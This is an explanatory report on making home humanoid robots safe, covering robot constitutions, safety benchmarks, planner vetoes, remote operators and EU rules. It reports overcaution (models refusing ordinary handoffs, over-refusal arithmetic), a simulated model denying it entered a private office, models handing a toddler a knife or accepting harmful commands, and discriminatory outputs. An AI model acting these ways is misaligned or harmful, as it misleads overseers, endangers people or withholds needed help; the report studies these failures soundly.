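Often an instruction is harmless, but danger appears while the robot is carrying it out, as when the oil starts to smoke after a request to "make some chips". *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that safeguards that simply halt the task handle such cases badly. A robot that stops when it sees smoke leaves the burner on. It needs to turn the burner off and, ideally, still finish cooking.

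### Rules a simple program can't check

A few lines of ordinary code can enforce some numerical safety rules. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), which presents a test for language models that direct humanoids near people, gives the example of limiting speed to 30% when a person is less than 1 metre away. "Do not hand the tool blade-first" is harder to enforce because no sensor reading corresponds to "blade-first". The software has to recognise the tool, find the sharp end and work out which way the person will take it.

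An extra sensor can sometimes make a hard rule easy to apply. A thermometer in the robot's fingertip would let it check whether bathwater is too hot by reading a single number, and a barcode on each pillbox would make medicines similarly easy to identify. Makers could probably remove several of the worst household hazards this way, at little cost. But they can't fit a sensor for every hazard, so the robot must rely on a learned model's interpretation of the scene for the others.

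### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example from Sermanet and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played a robot chef instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. It flagged a violation, cited a rule about fire and electricity, and proposed turning the stove off first.

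People can write such rules by hand, but they tend to overlook unusual dangers. Sermanet and colleagues therefore generated rules from pictures of hazards:

1. They took a real image of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it.
3. The vision-language model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the dining table.
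4. The same model wrote rules that would exclude the bad instructions, and the researchers assembled constitutions from these rules.

The process also produced test questions, which make up the first ASIMOV benchmark along with questions drawn from hospital injury reports and science-fiction dilemmas. The benchmark's main score is the alignment rate, the share of a model's judgements that match those of human raters.

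Generated rules are often too broad. "Never leave a person alone in the kitchen with a knife" would stop a robot from helping anyone cook. Sermanet and colleagues tried several automatic ways to amend rules, including one that uses counterfactuals, or altered versions of a situation. For the knife rule, a model might generate a case in which an adult is chopping onions, find that the rule gives the wrong answer, and rewrite it to apply only to small children. Amending one generated constitution raised its alignment rate, the share of judgements that were correct, from 68.7% to 80.6%.

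The best generated constitution scored 84.3%, higher than hand-written rules or no rules. About one judgement in six was still wrong, though some questions were deliberately difficult and people disagree about what is desirable.

A short constitution such as "do what's best for humanity" leaves nearly everything to the model's training. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive one held up better when the underlying model was hostile or compromised. They don't recommend one constitution for everybody, because laws and customs differ. Households differ too. Keeping pills on a bedside table is sensible in some homes but dangerous in one with a toddler. The owner can at least read and change the rules, which is impossible with a network's parameters.

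### Limits of the robot's own body

Whether an action is safe also depends on the robot's body. A robot that can lift 10 kilograms with each arm shouldn't pick up a 15-kilogram pot with one hand, even if the owner asks it to. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can apply such limits. Each model received a picture, a written limit and a request to point to the objects it could safely handle, and had to estimate weights and shapes from the picture alone.

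Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They made the most mistakes about what a particular gripper can hold. In one example, the gripper was a simple clamp that would drop any object it didn't grip near the object's centre of mass. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, all chose an unsafe place to grip.

The scoring was strict. If a model placed even one point on a forbidden object, its whole answer counted as a violation. If a picture held six objects that were too heavy, and a model wrongly chose each one 8% of the time, 39% of its answers would be violations ($1 - 0.92^6$). The error rate per object may be much lower than the headline rate, but a single error can still injure someone, for example if the robot drops a heavy pot on their foot.

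Jindal and colleagues then trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, first by imitating examples and then through reinforcement learning. For example, a model might estimate that the pot weighs 15 kilograms, compare that with the one-arm limit and conclude that the job takes both arms. The resulting models outperformed every leading model the team tested. Existing models also improved when they had more computing time to reason, but a robot has less time to reason when a pot is already slipping than when it is deciding whether to lift it.

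### Hospital reports and videos of accidents

The test of physical limits is one of three in ASIMOV-2.0. The other two are based on reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. In the injury test, the model reads a description of such an event and a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, and rates how dangerous the situation is before and after the action. In the video test, the model watches a generated clip of 5 to 10 seconds and identifies the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Five people rated each scenario in these two tests, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much.

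| Test | Scenarios | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 | Name the most likely injury | 92.3% right, average of the three leading models |
| Injury | 319 | Judge whether the risk was severe | 88.7%, same average |
| Injury | 319 | Judge how an action would change the risk | 74%, best models |
| Injury | 319 | Judge how severe the risk was after the action | 66%, best models |
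| Video | 287 | Find the last moment to intervene | Off by 0.75 seconds on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Constraints | 164 | Choose objects within the robot's limits | 38.6% to 75% violations |

The models were much better at recognising danger than at predicting how an action would affect it. A robot needs the second ability more, because it acts. The models' accuracy also fell from text to video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In 56% of clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment to intervene to within half a second of the raters' answer. That margin may be good enough for a child walking toward a socket, but a cup knocked off a worktop lands in less than half a second, so a robot that reacts half a second late can't catch it.

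All these models are more than a year old, and their successors probably score higher, but the gap between large and small models may persist. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury, and small models are the ones that fit on board a robot and respond quickly.

### A planner that can refuse or ask

In a layered controller, the embodied reasoning model that plans the task can also check, before each call to the vision-language-action model (VLA), whether the step is safe, whether the robot can do it, and whether anything important is unclear. If an owner says "run a bath for the baby" and the robot can't measure water temperature, the planner should refuse to fill the bath or ask someone to test the water. It should also keep watching after the VLA starts, and stop it if the baby climbs in early.

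Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests these abilities, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe VLA calls, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. The launch posts and model card contain no scores for it and refer to a separate safety report. In November, Parada said Gemini Robotics 2.5 also improved safety. The planner has fewer hazards to catch if the VLA itself avoids more of them.

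*ARC* (2026), which proposes a way to govern autonomous robots, calls the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model under set conditions and doesn't certify a complete robot or determine what that robot may do in a particular building. The criticism is fair, since the same planner could be safe on a robot with a thermometer on its hand and dangerous on a robot without one.

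Vetoes also work better on short steps. If the planner calls the VLA for "pick up the towel", it can veto the next step a few seconds later, but "get the bathroom ready" may cover minutes of movement. *LEASH* (2026), which adds three safety checks to the software that connects a general model to a robot, reports this problem. Long VLA skills make the robot faster but harder to supervise.

When to ask for help is partly a question of cost. If an action has probability $p$ of causing harm, the harm would cost $H$, and an interruption costs the owner $c$, the robot should ask whenever

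$$pH > c$$

If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a tablet is the wrong one and the harm is valued at $50,000, the expected loss is $50, so the robot should ask even if the owner values an undisturbed minute at a few dollars. Putting a toy in the wrong basket does almost no harm, so the robot should carry on without asking. The rule works only if the model's estimate of $p$ is realistic. If the model is confident about the wrong tablet, the robot won't ask, and the person who would have answered won't know there was anything to check.

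### Predicting the outcome as a video

A robot could also check an action beforehand by using a video world model, a network that takes the current camera image and a proposed series of movements and generates a video of the likely result. A second model checks the video for danger, such as a knife pointing at a person, and the robot drops the plan if that model finds any. Plans can be tested this way without putting a real person at risk.

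Google DeepMind has used this method mainly to test VLAs before putting them on robots. It compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of the controller and five tasks. The video model could predict which versions would do better and exposed behavior that broke safety rules. Running it before every movement in a home would be much harder, because the robot would have to generate and check each video before its surroundings changed.

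Even a perfect video prediction would not show some household dangers. Bath water at 60°C looks much like water at 38°C, apart from some steam, and a white heart tablet looks like a white painkiller. A thermometer for the water and a barcode for the tablet are more useful than a better prediction.

### From a test score to a moving robot

A model can answer a question about danger correctly and then do the dangerous thing. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday situations, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models almost always behaved well. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1, a much more capable model, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it had registered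 that it had entered it or might have.

The researchers attribute much of this to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. A rule against giving knives to toddlers has no effect if the model doesn't recognise the toddler. The researchers chose the situations to bring out failures, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate what would happen in real homes. The difference between the two formats is still strong evidence that a high score on written questions is a poor predictor of a robot's behaviour. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford reached a similar view in *Science Robotics*.

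Task success is also a poor measure of safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks a simulated robot's whole path against safety rules, not just the result. Controllers that completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of their runs. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, the robot broke at least one safety rule in 38% to 56% of successful runs. An owner therefore can't tell from Figure's count of 237 completed chores how many the robot did safely.

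Researchers have got model-driven robots to accept harmful commands, and Robocurve's RoboHarm benchmark, a test on real robot arms, recorded only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, according to Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026).

### Refusing too much

A robot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on many safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes IS-Bench, a 2025 test with 161 simulated household scenarios and 388 hazards. In that test, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer, but they finished fewer tasks.

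*LEASH* found something similar with newer models on a real robot. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. On the physical robot, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the same two GPT models never safely completed either of two such tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In many trials the robot never began. Many people would want a robot to decline the cleaver task, but passing a knife handle-first is ordinary kitchen help. Because both tasks involved blades, the results don't show how cautious these models would be about handing over a harmless object such as a towel.

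Even a low rate of wrong refusals becomes a nuisance because most instructions are safe. Suppose an owner gives a robot 50 instructions a day, and one instruction a week is dangerous. If the robot refuses 90% of dangerous instructions and 5% of safe ones, it will wrongly refuse about 17 times a week and rightly refuse about once. For half of its refusals to be right, it would have to wrongly refuse only about one in 390 safe instructions. An owner who gets 17 needless refusals a week will probably look for a way to turn refusals off.

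Refusal can also do harm. A person who can't get out of bed may depend on the robot for water, food and medicine, and if it refuses to handle her pillbox, she goes without a dose. Developers should therefore count failing to give needed help as a failure in the same test that counts dangerous actions.

### Unequal treatment

Refusal rates can differ greatly between people, which an average does not show. A robot that wrongly refuses 5% of requests overall might wrongly refuse 3% of those from most owners and 20% of those from owners with a speech impairment.

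Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), gave several language models decisions that a robot might face, to test whether they treated people differently by race, gender, religion, nationality or disability. Some outputs were openly discriminatory. For example, models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people. The results show that a general model can carry prejudices from its training text into a robot's decisions. But the tests used written descriptions and models that have since been replaced, so they can't show how a current humanoid would treat a visitor it sees at the door.

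Unequal performance is harder to notice than an insulting label. Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists both unequal performance and discriminatory output among the risks of the company's first on-board VLA. A robot might misunderstand some accents, or detect a person in a wheelchair later than one who is standing. Developers could test for this by repeating the same request hundreds of times and changing only the person who makes it. Household robots need such tests more than chatbots do, because a robot could hurt someone if it doesn't understand their request to let go.

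### Detecting people without a safety rating

Google DeepMind also uses its planner to keep robots away from people. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume work only once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 and warns that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

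Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026) goes further and forbids safety-critical uses, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, this would exclude much housework, such as carrying a hot pan past a child.

The usual reply is that such a model adds protection on top of certified layers, such as the safety-rated stop. The model can also slow the robot early, so that it needs the certified stop less often. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. If the model misses one person in 100 and the certified stop independently fails once in 10,000 times, both will fail together only once in a million times. But the failures are not independent if, for example, both layers use the same camera and flour on the lens can make both fail.

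The reply is convincing for collisions, where a certified layer can exist. It is much weaker for semantic harm, because no safety-rated part of a robot can tell whose tablets it is holding, so no lower layer will catch the planner's mistake. Devices in the house could provide the missing protection. A thermostatic valve can limit the temperature of the bath water, a cooker can switch itself off when a pan overheats, and a locked dispenser can release only the right person's pills at the right time. These devices already exist, and they work the same way whether a person or a robot is using them.

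## Remote operators and the supervision of many robots

When a robot's planner can't determine whose tablets the robot is holding, a person has to supply the answer. That person may be the owner in the next room, or an employee of the manufacturer in another country who is supervising forty other robots. Whether they can prevent an accident depends mostly on what they can see and how fast they can act.

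### Five forms of supervision

| Form | What the person sees | Time to act | Failures the person tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Live view from the robot's cameras, often in a virtual-reality (VR) headset | About half a second | Heat, weight and pressure; anything behind the robot |
| Approval of each task | A description of the job before it starts | None once the job is under way | Anything that changes later, such as a child coming in |
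| Help on request | The robot's question and its camera view | Seconds to minutes, depending on the queue | Mistakes the robot hasn't noticed |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Video from one or more robots | Several seconds | Sudden events, and rare ones after a long quiet spell |
| Later review of logs | Recordings, commands and sensor readings | Hours or days | Anything the robot didn't record |

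Suppose a robot is frying an egg and the oil begins to smoke. The owner approved the job ten minutes ago and has gone upstairs. If the planner misclassifies the smoke as steam, it won't alert a remote helper. Someone monitoring ten kitchens could stop the robot if they happened to be watching the right video feed, but the burner would stay on. A teleoperator would see the smoke and could turn the burner off. A reviewer would find the problem too late to help in this kitchen, but might discover that the same thing had happened in twenty others.

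The choice also determines the labor cost. Direct teleoperation requires one person per robot for as long as the robot works, while help on request requires a person only when something has gone wrong. Help on request is therefore the obvious choice for a large fleet, provided the robots can detect when they need help.

### When an operator controls NEO

According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default. For unfamiliar chores, owners can book an Expert, a 1X employee who connects at a set time and guides the robot remotely. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) adds that NEO learns from these sessions. Owners can also use a phone and a VR device to pilot the robot from anywhere. Anyone else who knows the password, such as a former partner, could presumably do the same.

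"Guiding" a robot could mean anything from giving it a spoken hint to fully controlling its arms. Fortune (2025) reported that when 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, an employee in a VR headset was controlling the robot's every move, and that 1X expected NEO to do most household tasks autonomously by 2026.

According to The Jerusalem Post, the owner decides in an app when an operator may take over and for which tasks, and can block any control they haven't approved. The Robot Report noted that 1X has also promised no-go zones, which are parts of the home the robot will never enter, and the ability to blur people's faces. Computerra, a Russian technology site, describes a glowing ring on the robot's head that shows when a session is under way. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, says NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot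 ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Families with young children did not qualify for the early adopter programme at first, according to Fortune.

These protections are sensible but have gaps. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of the bedroom, but a camera in the hallway can still see in through an open door. Blurring hides faces, but NEO's four microphones can still pick up voices. The software also has to leave at least a clear outline of each person, because blurring whole bodies would make it harder for the operator to keep the robot's arms away from people.

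1X says openly that it wants the footage. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better", Børnich told the Wall Street Journal. He describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which owners who share more data get a robot that works better. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners can opt out of some collection and sharing of data from the video feed.

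1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before orders opened, covers data from the company's website, such as payment details and cookies. It doesn't mention video from the robot or the people who watch it, and it sets no fixed period for keeping any data. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't mention operators or footage either, and leave further conditions to the terms of sale that customers receive at purchase. The terms of sale would need to state how long 1X keeps a session's video and what happens when an owner asks for its deletion, since deleting a clip doesn't remove what a neural network has already learned from it.

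Other companies have written more specific rules for similar products. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, for the company's four-legged robot, excludes images and audio from routine performance data and requires the user to take an express action to send them. SimpliSafe's *Smart Alarm Indoor Camera* says the alarm company's staff get live video only during an alarm, and that a light on the camera blinks amber while they watch. However, an alarm lasts a few minutes, and an Expert might watch for an hour while folding a family's laundry.

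### Visitors, children and domestic staff

The owner who books an Expert session consents on behalf of everyone else in the house. A guest may not know that the robot has an operator, a toddler can't consent, and a cleaner or carer who objects may risk losing the job. The IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, guidance from a professional body for privacy specialists, sets out the principle that anyone who shares a space with an autonomous robot should be able to make informed decisions about their privacy, and a setting in the owner's app doesn't meet that standard for the cleaner.

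Household cameras have already caused this kind of harm. In 2022, the journalist Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that contract workers hired to label images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of them in social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a boy lying on a hallway floor with his face visible. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of the camera company Ring had watched thousands of recordings of women in private parts of their homes. The people involved in both cases had access through their work and didn't need to hack anything. Børnich has conceded that security breaches are also always a risk.

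A humanoid can collect more personal information than a fixed camera because it walks around, opens cupboards and handles letters and medicines. Owners could reduce the privacy risk by booking remote sessions for times when only adults who have agreed are at home. Makers could have the robot announce aloud when an operator connects and let anyone present end the session by voice. A cleaner might still hesitate to use that command in front of her employer, so a written agreement to keep operators offline during her hours would protect her better.

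TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* asked readers how they felt about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it an awful breach of privacy, 48 were happy to let 1X train NEO in their homes, and 409, the largest group, had doubts but still liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Readers who answer such polls aren't a representative sample, and the question covered only their own homes, not homes they might visit or clean.

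### Videos that don't say who is steering

Buyers who want to know how much help a robot needs will often start with the maker's videos. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of them, from six makers, on 28 October 2026. For five videos, three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTech, neither the video nor the maker's page stated whether the robot was acting by itself. Figure's three videos carried a statement that the robot was autonomous, and AgiBot's had partial labels. Token Runner didn't check 1X's video because it had no captions. None of the ten stated when a person was steering.

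A missing label doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot, and a label is only the maker's claim. Ten videos are also a very small sample. But makers can label a video when they want to. Unitree marked a post in September as fully autonomous, then launched its newest robot in a post that had no such label and drew 14.7 million impressions.

The Wall Street Journal tested 1X's NEO robot and found that an operator in another room was doing the chores. The reviewer Marques Brownlee then pointed out that 1X's video had marked two scenes, opening the door and putting away dishes, as autonomous. Børnich confirmed that every scene marked as AI was fully autonomous. Other makers could copy this scene-by-scene labelling at almost no cost. A useful label would also give the number of attempts.

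### How many robots can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple formula for fan-out:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

*Neglect time*, $NT$, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time*, $IT$, is how long a person then needs to get it working again. One person can supervise $NT/IT + 1$ robots, so if a robot runs for 13 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one person can supervise 13/2 + 1 = 7.5 robots. The fraction counts the robots that can run unattended while the person helps one, and the 1 adds the robot receiving help.

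Doubling the neglect time to 26 minutes raises fan-out to 14, and so does halving the interaction time to one minute. A screen that halves the interaction time by helping the operator understand the problem faster can therefore raise fan-out as much as a robot that gets stuck half as often, and it is probably cheaper to build.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that robots never need help at the same time and that the operator can switch between them instantly. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to a similar model and tested it in a drone simulation. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of what a drone was doing and failing to notice that it needed attention. A 67% reduction would lower the household example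 from 7.5 robots per operator to 2.5. Household robots differ from drones, but an operator who switches between homes has just as much to catch up on.

### Staffing a fleet of 1,000 robots

Suppose that 1,000 working robots each need help four times an hour for two minutes. The average number of busy operators is

$$1{,}000 \times 4 \times \frac{2}{60} \approx 133$$

which matches the fan-out formula, since 1,000/7.5 is also 133. A company that employed exactly this many would have a queue that kept growing, because calls arrive at random and time lost in a quiet minute can't be recovered in a busy one. The table uses a standard approximation for call centres, with calls that arrive at random and vary in length around two minutes.

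| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 134 | about 93% | 3 minutes |
| 145 | about 22% | 10 seconds |
| 157 | about 2% | 5 seconds |

Adding eleven operators makes an unusable service fairly good, and adding another twelve nearly eliminates the wait. Larger fleets need fewer operators per robot because random peaks grow more slowly than the average load. Ten separate companies with 100 robots each would need more operators in total than one company with 1,000 robots to provide the same service.

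But household calls don't arrive evenly, because many owners will want dinner cleared at about the same time. If the call rate doubled in the evening, the company would need about 300 operators to keep waits this rare. Faults can also affect many robots at once. If a network problem made 400 robots request help simultaneously, the last would wait at least four minutes even with 157 operators on duty.

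The service needs more employees than seats. If the robots work eight hours a day, seven days a week, and each employee spends 35 hours a week at a console, 157 seats require about 250 people. Round-the-clock service requires about 750, or three employees for every four robots. A robot that works three hours a day would use 12 hours of operator time a month, so NEO's $499 monthly fee would bring in about $42 for each of those hours, and that money also has to pay for the robot.

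Four requests an hour may be too high. At the pace Figure's test allowed, a robot would do about four chores an hour. If it failed at 44% of them, as Helix 2.5 did, and detected every failure, it would request help about 1.8 times an hour. But an operator who takes over a half-made bed may need more than two minutes.

### Delay, inattention and slow takeover

A teleoperator always sees events after a delay, and commands take time to reach the robot. If the video takes 150 milliseconds to arrive, the operator takes 250 to react, and the command takes another 150 to reach the robot, the robot responds 0.55 seconds after the event. At its walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, NEO covers 77 centimetres in that time. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, it covers just over a metre.

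Experiments show that people can adapt to delay, but only by slowing down. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had volunteers work a simple remote hand with delays of up to about three seconds. The volunteers moved the hand a little, waited to see the result and then moved it again. This method works for an object that stays still, such as a block on a table, but it is too slow to catch a glass that is already slipping.

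Shorter delays also affect fine work. In *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014), Xu, Perez and colleagues tested 16 medical students on a robotic surgery simulator. Delays of up to 200 milliseconds mildly affected how well the students handled the instruments. The effect grew between 300 and 700 milliseconds and became very large beyond 800. Picking up a sock needs less precision than surgery, so operators of household robots can probably tolerate more delay for most chores, though perhaps not for pushing a plug into a socket.

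People who only watch tend to miss more as time passes. In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four during the second. A good home robot would give the person monitoring it even less to do, and serious hazards would be much rarer than double jumps, so live monitoring becomes less effective as the robot improves.

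Even an alert person needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A walking NEO would cover more than 6 metres in 4.6 seconds.

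Remote staff therefore can't replace the onboard protective stop, which has to react within a fraction of a second. They are much better suited to decisions that can wait. A robot should ask about a pan of hot oil while the pan is still on the hob, because once the robot has picked it up, it has to hold the oil while it waits for the operator to respond.

### How robotaxi companies do it

Robotaxis are the best available comparison, because companies already run thousands of them without a driver. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can contact a remote agent for more information (Waymo, 2024). While it waits, the car keeps using its sensors and may resolve the situation before the agent answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) distinguishes this help from remote driving, and the car can reject the advice.

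Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The figures are from February 2026 and are probably out of date. Herger (2026) reported in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that by September Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas and did not disclose its fleet size.

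*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, records that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help. Waymo's staffing figures allow an estimate. If all 70 agents were always busy, they could give each car an average of 1.4 minutes of help an hour. The true figure is probably lower, because agents need spare time for busy periods and, according to Futurism, the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the police. It could be higher for cars on the road if much of the fleet was parked.

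Each household robot in the staffing example makes four two-minute requests an hour, which take up 8 minutes of operator time. To match Waymo's ratio, or 23 operators for 1,000 robots, each robot would have to cut its requests to about one every 86 minutes. A short answer is often enough for a car, but a robot that can't get a pillow into its case needs someone to move its hands, which takes longer and requires a better connection.

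The inquiry also found large differences in delay. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Of the companies in the inquiry, only Tesla goes beyond advice and lets its staff drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour.

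If the connection to the remote operator fails, self-driving cars from several companies move to a *minimal risk condition*, typically by pulling over to the side of the road. A home robot has no equivalent that works for every task. If it freezes while holding a pan of boiling water, it may drop the pan or block the only way out of the kitchen. If it is helping someone out of bed and supporting half their weight, both stopping and letting go can cause a fall. The safe way to stop depends on what the robot is holding, so the maker has to store a separate routine on the robot for each task.

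Remote advice can be wrong. Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo had said that its cars could reject bad suggestions, but this one didn't. An operator who mistakes one white tablet for another could cause a similar failure in a home, and the robot would probably have less information to use in overruling the operator.

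Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports that robotaxi fleets can still require workers for field response, maintenance and cleaning. A field worker can reach a stranded car on a public street, but a humanoid that falls inside a locked home will have to wait until the owner returns.

### Permissions by risk in homes and on building sites

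Because remote help is slow and can fail, a maker could decide in advance which tasks a robot may do under each form of supervision. The table sketches one way to do this.

| Worst likely result | In a home | On a building site | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Tidying toys, folding towels | Sweeping, sorting offcuts | Help on request, with later review of logs |
| Damage or minor injury | Loading dishes, watering plants | Carrying boards in an area closed to people | Approval of each task and help on request, with live monitoring at first |
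| Serious injury | Frying, handling medicines, helping someone stand | Drilling overhead, holding a heavy beam | A capable person on site who can stop the robot and make the situation safe |
| Death or major damage, with no safe way to stop | Lifting someone without another person's help | Live electrical work, work on gas pipes | Not permitted |

The category has to depend on the household as well as the task. Loading dishes belongs in a higher row when a toddler can reach the knives in the rack. NEO's ban on hot, heavy and sharp objects is a crude version of this scheme that keeps the robot mostly in the first two rows, but it is much easier to enforce than a model's judgement about each situation.

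Building sites suit the scheme fairly well. A site manager can close off a corridor, appoint a trained worker to stay near the robot and keep everyone else away. That worker can also notice things a camera misses, such as the smell of a burning motor. Thick walls and unfinished floors may make the network unreliable, which is another reason to put the supervisor on site. Operators will also see other contractors' employees, so the site needs the same privacy rules as a home where a cleaner works.

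In homes, the scheme works worst for the people who might benefit most from a robot. Someone who lives alone and can't get out of bed unaided is in the house, but she can't pull the robot off herself or take a pan off the heat. Under the scheme, the robot couldn't help her stand unless a carer came, and it adds much less once the carer is there. Makers could move some tasks into a safer row by changing the equipment, such as by adding a locked pill dispenser or a fixed hoist that holds the person's weight if the robot stops. Without such equipment, a remote operator isn't a good enough substitute for the carer.

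The scheme also conflicts with the privacy measures. If a family books Expert sessions for when nobody is at home, it protects its visitors' privacy, but nobody is there to step in. That is a good tradeoff for toys and towels. Any task in the third row needs someone in the room, and that person should know that an operator is watching.

Makers could then relax supervision as evidence accumulates. They would first have to separate interventions that prevented harm from those that only saved time, because a robot that often needs help with pillowcases may still be safe. To show with 95% confidence that robots need a safety intervention in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of one kind, a maker would need about 3,000 such tasks with no safety interventions, or about 4,700 with one. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each do the task once a day would complete 3,000 in three days, while one robot would need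 more than eight years. The fleet's average may not apply to an unusual home, however, so a new household should start with closer supervision than the average would justify.

A falling intervention rate can also mislead, because it may mean that the robot has improved, that supervisors have stopped paying attention, or that the planner has become overconfident and no longer triggers requests for help. Reviewers can distinguish these causes by watching recordings of a random sample of tasks in which nobody intervened. A sample of 300 with no missed hazards may be enough for handling towels. Frying would require thousands of recordings, and the owners would have to agree to let strangers watch them.

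## Approval, software updates and the power to stop a fleet

A remote operator can correct one robot at a time, but a fault in the maker's software affects every robot that runs it. Governments can require checks before a robot goes on sale, and they can order a repair or recall after it has hurt someone. The European Union relies more on checks before sale, while the United States mostly leaves household products alone until a problem appears. Both approaches suit machines that stay the same after purchase, but a software update can give a humanoid new skills and new ways to cause harm overnight.

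### Selling a home humanoid in the EU

Makers who sell machines in the EU attach the CE mark to declare that their products meet EU safety rules. Until 19 January 2027, a 2006 directive sets the rules for machinery, and at least one humanoid has already been certified under it. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland certified Mornine, a robot from AiMOGA, a unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery, for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity. AiMOGA calls Mornine the first humanoid with all three certificates.

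The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Some guides, including one by the law firm Osborne Clarke, give 14 January, which was an error in the original text that the European Union corrected in its *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Lawmakers postponed several AI deadlines in July 2026 but did not change this date, as *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the testing company Intertek, notes. The table combines the July changes with a timeline from *Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS.

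| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers must report security holes that attackers are using |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as radio equipment |

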